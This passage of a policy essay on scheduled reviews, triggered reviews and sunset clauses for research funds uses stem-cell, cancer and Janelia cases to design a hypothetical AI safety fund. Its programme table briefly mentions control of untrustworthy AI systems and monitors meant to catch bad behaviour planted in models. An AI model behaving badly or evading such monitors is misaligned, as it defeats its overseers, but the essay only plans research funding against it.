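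Another simplification is that the whole agenda goes out of date at once, at a steady rate. Real priorities go out of date one at a time, and in AI research the news often comes in bursts, when a new model appears or several groups report the same failure. A fund on a two-year cycle that held its review in February 2025 would have missed Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders by a month and waited until 2027 to discuss them.

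### Reviews set off by events

A founding instrument can avoid such waits by naming events that require a review. If the fund in the example reviewed its agenda only when someone noticed it was stale, and someone always noticed within six months, it would lose about £3.3 million a year on average, compared with £9.7 million if it held a review every two years. Even with two false alarms for each real one, it would lose about £5.2 million a year.

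Triggered reviews lose their advantage if nobody notices the trigger, because the fund then holds no review. Researchers who depend on a line of work have little reason to report its failure, and a public funder may not see the newest AI systems. Triggers therefore work best as an addition to scheduled reviews.

A trigger could have prompted a review of CIRM's shared laboratories. Their justification depended on a federal rule, and the date of that rule's change was public. If CIRM had been required to reconsider the laboratories when federal policy changed, it would have done so in 2009, before it committed the extra $21.5 million. The governing board might still have kept them for training, but it would have had to give that reason.

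Australian law seems not to allow this. Normally a body that can make a legal instrument can also amend or revoke it, but the 2015 Act excludes that rule for both the Strategy and the Priorities. Once the advisory board has issued a list, it apparently has to wait until the two years are up before changing it. This does little harm when the themes are as broad as Australia's, but a fund with specific priorities in a fast-moving field could lose a great deal.

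Choosing which events should trigger a review is difficult. A vague trigger, such as "significant scientific developments", lets anyone with a grievance demand a review, and founders cannot list every development in advance. A short list of observable events, plus a rule that lets a few members of the review panel call a review, would probably cover most cases.

### Does review let politics and grantees back in?

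One drawback of scheduled review is that each review gives elected officials and other interested parties a chance to regain influence over the money. In Australia the health minister appoints all but one of the advisory board's members and can give it written directions on how to do its work. At CIRM, 25 of 35 governing board members had conflicts of interest in a single funding round, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell agency lists own board members with conflicts of interest*.

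Existing grantees benefited from CIRM's 2013 review, despite the loss of the shared laboratories. The $200 million went into a scheme open only to people and institutions with certain earlier CIRM awards. This was reasonable because the aim was to finish promising work quickly, but newcomers could not compete for the largest sum moved in the review.

One response is to use external members, as the Institute of Medicine committee proposed. People who cannot receive the fund's money have less reason to protect its old priorities. It also matters who appoints them. CIRM's advisers were mostly from outside the state, but the president had chosen them, and they called it "self-evident" that his agency had transformed its field. An academy of sciences or a similar body could make the appointments instead. Conflict-of-interest rules also help, but CIRM's left four people to decide for a governing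 board of 29, so it is better to recruit members without conflicts.

Published criteria make interference easier to spot. Australia's advisory board must consider matters listed in the Act, and its Strategy cannot require the fund to support a particular person or project. A minister who wants a favourite institute to win has to act outside the document, where others can see it. But criteria cannot settle what counts as a good reason. Jensen (2026), in *California's Cell/Gene Therapy Program Critized for Non-Scientific Priorities*, reported a University of Southern California scientist's complaint that "non-scientific preferences" were driving some of CIRM's new priorities. CIRM set those priorities after a long internal review of how to spend its remaining $3.86 billion. Its *Strategic Allocation Framework (SAF) Recommendations* (2025) give preference to therapies for diseases that affect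 Californians. A scientist may find that preference arbitrary even if a Californian taxpayer does not.

The most important safeguard is to let reviewers change the fund's priorities but not its total budget. If a review can shrink or close the fund, laboratories will treat each one as a budget vote. In the model, if each two-yearly review had a one-in-five chance of cancelling the fund, the average loss would rise from £9.7 million to £13.7 million a year. In Australia, the advisory board writes the priorities and the government decides the funding separately, as it did when it added A$508.5 million over four years in the May 2026 budget.

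Politics can sometimes improve a review, because elected officials may notice that a fund neglects something the public cares about, such as the price of the treatments it pays for. They can make their case to the reviewers in public like anyone else, as long as they cannot threaten the budget while doing so.

### Review terms for an AI safety fund

A fund for AI safety research needs two review intervals because the field's techniques change much faster than its main problems. The main problems have lasted about ten years, so reviewing them every five years should be enough. One in five of the agendas in the 2023 survey disappeared within a year. If that were the yearly chance of an agenda going stale, the formula would give a review about every 17 months. That share probably overstates the real rate, so two years is a reasonable interval for reviewing techniques. This resembles the Australian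 arrangement, except that the two-year list should name particular lines of work and rank them.

The law should require the fund to reconsider a line of work within 60 days if:

- two independent groups find that a simpler method does the same job as well or better
- a developer or a government tester reports that a safety method the fund supports works less well on a new model
- AI systems can do, at an agreed standard, work that the fund pays people to do
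- a law, company policy or other outside condition that justified the work changes

Most of these events would call for a few days' work on one topic, not a full review. The instrument could limit each topic to one triggered review a year, so that researchers do not spend their time defending themselves.

A panel of seven would be large enough. An outside scientific body should appoint its members, none of whom should hold the fund's grants. Some should come from neighbouring fields such as computer security or aircraft and nuclear safety. Many of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that build them. The panel should hear from them but not give them votes, because the fund may need to pay for research that their employers would prefer not to see. Unlike CIRM's advisers, who spoke only to successful applicants, the panel should also hear from applicants the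 fund rejected.

For each line of work, the panel should say whether the fund would start it today, given what it now knows, and what result would change that judgment. The fund's board would then have 60 days to accept the advice or publish its reasons for refusing, and the fund's managers could use their reallocation powers to move the money. The panel would have no say over the budget's size.

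Slow research, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, needs some protection from the two-year cycle. The fund could put perhaps 15% of its money into long projects, mostly theory, that the panel reviews only every five years. The panel would choose the projects, and each would have to compete again to keep its place after five years.

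## Sunset clauses and fixed terms

A sunset clause ends a body, a budget or a priority on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. A scheduled review can have the same date and use the same evidence, but if the board does nothing afterwards, the priority continues even if the review was critical. Under a sunset clause, the supporters of an ageing programme therefore have to win a vote to keep it, whereas under a review its critics have to win one to end it.

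Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) examined laws written to expire on a set date, which make up a significant part of what Congress passes. Gersen thought such laws especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can act early on thin information and decide again when they know more. This is the option-value argument applied to legislation. Kysar (2011), however, argued that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

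### Four things that can expire

| What expires | Example | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Texas's cancer research institute, on 1 September 2029 | The agency closes and its grantees lose their funder |
| Its money | California's first $3 billion in stem cell bonds | The agency still exists but has nothing to award |
| A programme | Any programme of the NIH's Common Fund | The fund can spend the money on something else |
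| A single priority | Australia's two-year list for its medical research fund | The fund keeps its money but needs a new list |

A sunset clause on the funding body or its money puts the whole research effort at risk on the expiry date, as a yearly budget vote does. When only a programme or priority expires, total funding stays the same and the debate is only about how to spend it.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models how legislatures renew temporary laws. Its main result is that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy itself. When a research agency expires, the alternative is no research programme, which suits any legislator who wants the money for something else. When a programme expires inside a protected fund, the alternative is other research with the same purpose, and the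 people voting presumably all support that purpose. Applying a model of legislatures to a research board is a stretch, but the logic seems sound.

### Sunset laws in the American states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. An earlier federal example is the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798, which contained a clause ending the law with President John Adams's term, according to the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets. By 1982, 35 states had passed sunset laws, and a third of them had extended the laws to more agencies, according to *The Status of Sunset in the States*, a report by the citizens' lobbying group Common Cause.

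Enthusiasm for sunset laws had faded by the 1990s. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on whether they work as mixed and reports that several states repealed or replaced theirs. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

Sunset reviews can end a policy that an organised lobby wants to keep. In 1980 Florida let its public service commission's power to regulate trucking companies lapse, although the Florida Trucking Association and others fought hard to keep it. According to an account in the files of the Alaska Legislature, which collected material on other states' laws, the review was one of the most intensive that Florida's legislature had ever conducted. The commission kept its other powers, so the case is closer to ending a priority than to closing a fund.

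Most bodies that go through a review survive it, usually with changes. Woodard and Howe's *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* reported in 1989 that Colorado's legislature had re-examined virtually every surviving regulatory agency at least twice. This leaves out the agencies that the reviews ended, so it shows how thorough the process was but not how often it closed agencies.

Texas created its sunset system, one of the most developed, in 1977. A commission of senators, House members and public appointees reviews about 20 to 30 of some 130 bodies in each two-year cycle, so each body is reviewed roughly every nine to 13 years. The agency first evaluates itself. Commission staff then check the evaluation, hear from interested parties and publish recommendations, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The agency continues only if the legislature then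 passes a bill. The process takes a lot of work from the agency, its clients and the legislature, so it costs more than the salaries of the commission's staff.

In *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the Sunset Advisory Commission credits the process with abolishing unnecessary agencies and lowering spending. The commission is judging its own work, and Archbridge's description of the wider research is a reason for caution. The record also transfers poorly to research. Ending a licensing board immediately reduces the rules that people in that trade face, but ending a research funder breaks up laboratories that the state may have to spend years rebuilding if it reverses the decision.

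### A cancer institute whose end date keeps moving

The Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) closely resembles California's stem cell agency (CIRM). Texas voters wrote it into the state constitution in 2007 and approved another $3 billion for it in 2019, bringing the total to $6 billion. It is somewhat less insulated from the legislature than CIRM, because the legislature appropriates the bond money, up to $300 million a year. CPRIT's *Agency Strategic Plan* (2026) reports 2,285 grants worth $4.1 billion since late 2009.

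CPRIT's law also has a sunset clause. Unless the legislature continues the institute, its founding chapter expires and the institute closes on 1 September 2029, according to Counsel Stack's *Sunset Provision* (2026), which reproduces the text. Agency records kept by the Texas Comptroller (2007, with later revisions) show that the legislature moved the closing date from 2021 to 2023 in one law and from 2023 to 2029 in another.

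The agency's last sunset review was in 1998–1999, when it was still the Texas Cancer Council, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Cancer Council*. Its first review as CPRIT is scheduled for 2028–2029, ten years after voters doubled its total funding to $6 billion. CPRIT awards about $280 million a year, so by September 2029 it should have awarded about $5 billion of that total.

The Texas Legislature may not have meant to shield CPRIT. It often moves such dates, and one bill changed the education agency's date from 2027 to 2029. A legislature can postpone an end date with one line in a bill about something else.

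State law requires CPRIT's oversight committee to review, revise and adopt its priorities every year, so they did not have to wait for the sunset review. The legislature also overhauled CPRIT's grant rules in 2013, after a scandal over an award that had skipped proper review. The prospect of abolition seems to have had little to do with the annual reviews or the overhaul. Texas has nevertheless put a newer research funder on the same kind of schedule. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas* lists the funder's next review for 2034–2035.

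### The NIH Common Fund

The NIH puts end dates on its programmes instead. Its Common Fund pays for research that no single NIH institute would take on alone. The fund grew out of a 2004 plan called the Roadmap. Congress made it permanent in the NIH Reform Act of 2006 but still votes on its money each year, so its funding is not durable.

The NIH limited each programme to five to ten years and said long-term support was "not consistent with the intent of the Common Fund". The fund now supports more than 20 programmes. Most cost $25 million to $50 million a year, according to *Washington Update*, a bulletin from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, which estimates a programme's full cost at $125 million to $500 million. Programme leaders know from the start that the fund will not renew their programmes indefinitely.

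When a programme ends, others are supposed to continue its useful parts. According to NIH's *Common Fund Program Lifecycle*, the institutes may fund follow-up research prompted by the results, or an institute or another organisation may take over the databases and tools it finds useful. Getting this support is a harder test than a favourable report, because whoever continues the work has a limited budget and must give up something else.

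The test is biased, though, because a resource that helps 20 institutes a little may not be worth the full cost to any one of them, and the Common Fund exists because institutes neglect such work. The NIH says the impact of many programmes often lasts beyond their time in the fund. That is plausible, but the claim comes from a budget document written to justify the fund, and it does not separate the programmes that found support elsewhere from those that did not.

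The ten-year limit also prevents an excellent programme from staying where it is, even though a founder might want it to. In return, the NIH gets reliable turnover. The agency can end a programme without proving that the programme failed, which is less insulting to the people who ran it.

### Janelia's fifteen-year terms

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, owns the Janelia Research Campus, a set of laboratories in Virginia. HHMI's endowment had already passed $11 billion when the institute was planning the campus, according to C&EN's *HHMI's Janelia Farm Sets Scientific Focus*. Janelia does not depend on legislators, because it takes no government grants and its scientists may not raise outside money. If insulation caused priority lock-in, Janelia would be a good place to look for it.

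About 12 years after HHMI's Janelia campus opened in 2006, its founding director, Gerald Rubin, and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, described early signs of lock-in there in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*. They had found that without pressure from management the campus drifted slowly towards convention, putting more effort into keeping successful programmes alive and less into taking risks.

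Their remedy was to limit each research area to 15 years. If Janelia's work succeeded, they reasoned, the field would mature and other funders would pay for it. If it had not succeeded after a reasonable time, Janelia should perhaps accept that it had failed. They did not think anyone could recognise the right moment to stop when it came, so they fixed a date in advance. They settled on 15 years by looking at how far the original areas had come in 12. Janelia would eventually run three areas at a time and replace one every five years, so that the whole campus would never change direction at once.

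Janelia's first turnover of research areas was gentle. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought, began in 2019 with founders drawn from Janelia's existing neurobiologists. 4D Cellular Physiology, the study of how cells work together in tissues and organs, followed in 2022. Toolmaking, one of the two original interests, stayed as a permanent core area alongside Computation and Theory, and neither has a set term.

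In June 2026 Janelia decided to close both new areas. They had run for about seven and four years, and on the original plan they would have lasted until about 2034 and 2037. McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that the campus would concentrate on *Danionella*, a small fish whose body stays transparent in adulthood, which lets researchers watch its whole brain at work. Six to eight rodent laboratories have about three years to finish their work and relocate, and each researcher gets another $1 million to help with the move.

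Rubin told McMurray that both areas employed first-rate scientists but failed Janelia's own test of whether the work would happen anywhere else. Two outside neuroscientists thought the choice of fish made sense, while a third was dismayed to see so much money go to a niche topic of uncertain value. The founders of the 2019 area could not have considered the case for switching, since biologists only identified the species that neuroscientists favour as a separate one in 2021, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

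No area at Janelia has yet reached the end of its 15 years. The 2026 change came from managers using their judgment in a way Rubin and O'Shea had once thought too difficult, not from the end date. The case is good evidence that an insulated institution can drop its priorities quickly. It is also a warning about fixed terms, because Janelia planned to finish each area by a certain date but did not promise to continue it until then. One group leader told McMurray, "All promises of long-term stability have been broken." Group leaders had accepted small laboratories and five-year contracts in return for the chance to do slow work. Some are leaving after four or five years, which the same person considered long enough to set up experiments but too short to publish them.

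ARIA's law protects the agency from closure for ten years but sets no date on which it must close. A fund can set both a period in which it will not normally stop a programme and a date after which it will not continue the programme without a fresh decision.

### Politics, departures and the last-minute rush

People who want research funding to last have good reasons to dislike end dates. Renewal brings politics back, because a fund's managers have to please whoever decides whether it continues. An agency such as CIRM, which needed voters to pass Proposition 14, has a strong incentive to favour projects that appeal to voters.

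If only the priorities expire, the fund's board can decide what comes next without persuading any politician, and any money that grantees lose stays in the fund. Existing grantees will still lobby, however. They know exactly what they stand to lose, while the people who would get the money next may not know it yet, so the board will hear mostly from existing grantees. This is a smaller problem than a vote on the whole budget, and outside reviewers can reduce it, but expiry does not solve it.

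The second complaint is that good people leave before the end date. Rubin and O'Shea expected rival institutions to recruit Janelia's scientists heavily as a research area neared its end. They regarded that as a sign of success and planned transitional funding to help people leave. This is less comforting for a public AI safety fund, because its best researchers, trained at public expense, would probably go to the companies whose systems they had been studying.

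A standing fund can let a team whose programme is ending apply to the next one, and a board that decides a year ahead gives the team time to do so. This works best where skills carry over, as they did from embryonic to iPS cells, and less well for someone whose whole career is in a method that the board has just rejected.

The rush to spend is the easiest objection to answer. Government agencies tend to spend heavily just before their budgets lapse because they lose whatever they do not use. CIRM's goals became less realistic as its money ran down, when it had a reason to hurry because it would soon be unable to fund further results. A programme manager inside a standing fund has less reason to hurry if unspent money returns to the common pool. Managers may still rush out results to win renewal, but longer terms help, as does judging programmes on evidence that cannot be produced quickly.

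### An AI safety fund whose programmes expire

Suppose the hypothetical Guaranteed Fund, which receives $50 million a year, becomes permanent. The board divides the money into programmes, and each programme ends on a fixed date unless a majority votes to renew it based on evidence the board specified at the start.

| Programme | Yearly money | Term | Evidence for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of AI systems | $12.5 million | 5 years | A developer or government has changed a decision because of the testers' findings |
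| Control of untrustworthy systems | $10 million | 5 years | The safeguards held when an outside team used a current model to attack them |
| Interpretability | $7.5 million | 3 years | A funded method has beaten a simpler one at a task chosen in advance |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | $7.5 million | 3 years | The monitors catch most of the bad behaviour that testers plant in recent models |
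| Theory | $7.5 million | 10 years | Outside mathematicians judge that the work has answered, or substantially narrowed, a stated question |
| Reserve | $5 million | None | None |

On average, about $10 million a year, a fifth of the budget, would come up for renewal. The first terms should have different lengths to spread out the renewal dates. If one renewal in ten failed through deadlock or carelessness, the fund would mistakenly end about $1 million a year of sound work, but that money would still go to AI safety. A similar failure in a vote on the fund itself would stop all $50 million a year.

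The board would vote a year before each end date. For a three-year programme this leaves only two years of results to judge, which is a drawback and a reason not to set terms much below three years. Staff in a programme that lapses would have a year's notice, followed by the six months' wind-down pay suggested earlier. For a $7.5 million programme this pay would be at most $3.75 million, which the reserve can cover. For the testing programme it could reach $6.25 million, so the fund would need to build up its reserve first.

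Texas shows why the board should not be free to postpone the end date, so the instrument could allow one six-month extension and treat anything longer as a renewal. Janelia shows that some protection is also needed before that date. The board could still close a programme early under its ordinary reallocation rules, but it would have to publish its reasons and give staff the same notice and pay.

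The evidence has to show whether the reason for the programme still holds, as well as how the programme has performed. A sunset vote on CIRM's shared laboratories in 2011 would almost certainly have renewed them for their performance, although the original reason for them had gone. Criteria can also end a programme when its research is most needed. OpenAI's finding that written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its newest model might make the monitoring programme fail its test just when finding out why became most useful. In that case the board should let the programme end and allow its researchers to propose a new one, with a new question and a new test. That is more honest than stretching the old criterion, and it lets other teams compete.

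Theory gets ten years because results can take a long time to appear, as they did at the Alignment Research Center. Janelia also made an exception for its theorists, giving them no end date. The ten-year term would apply to the programme, and the projects inside it would still compete for their places every five years. Mathematicians would lose some of the security of a permanent post, but the limit would stop a small group from holding the same money for decades merely because nobody felt qualified to object.

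A three-year term is still long for a field in which sparse autoencoders became popular and then lost support in about two years. The two-yearly and triggered reviews would have to identify changes like that, and the end date would deal with problems that the reviewers noticed but the board preferred to leave alone. If AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves, even three years may be too long, so the founding instrument should set maximum terms and let the board choose shorter ones.
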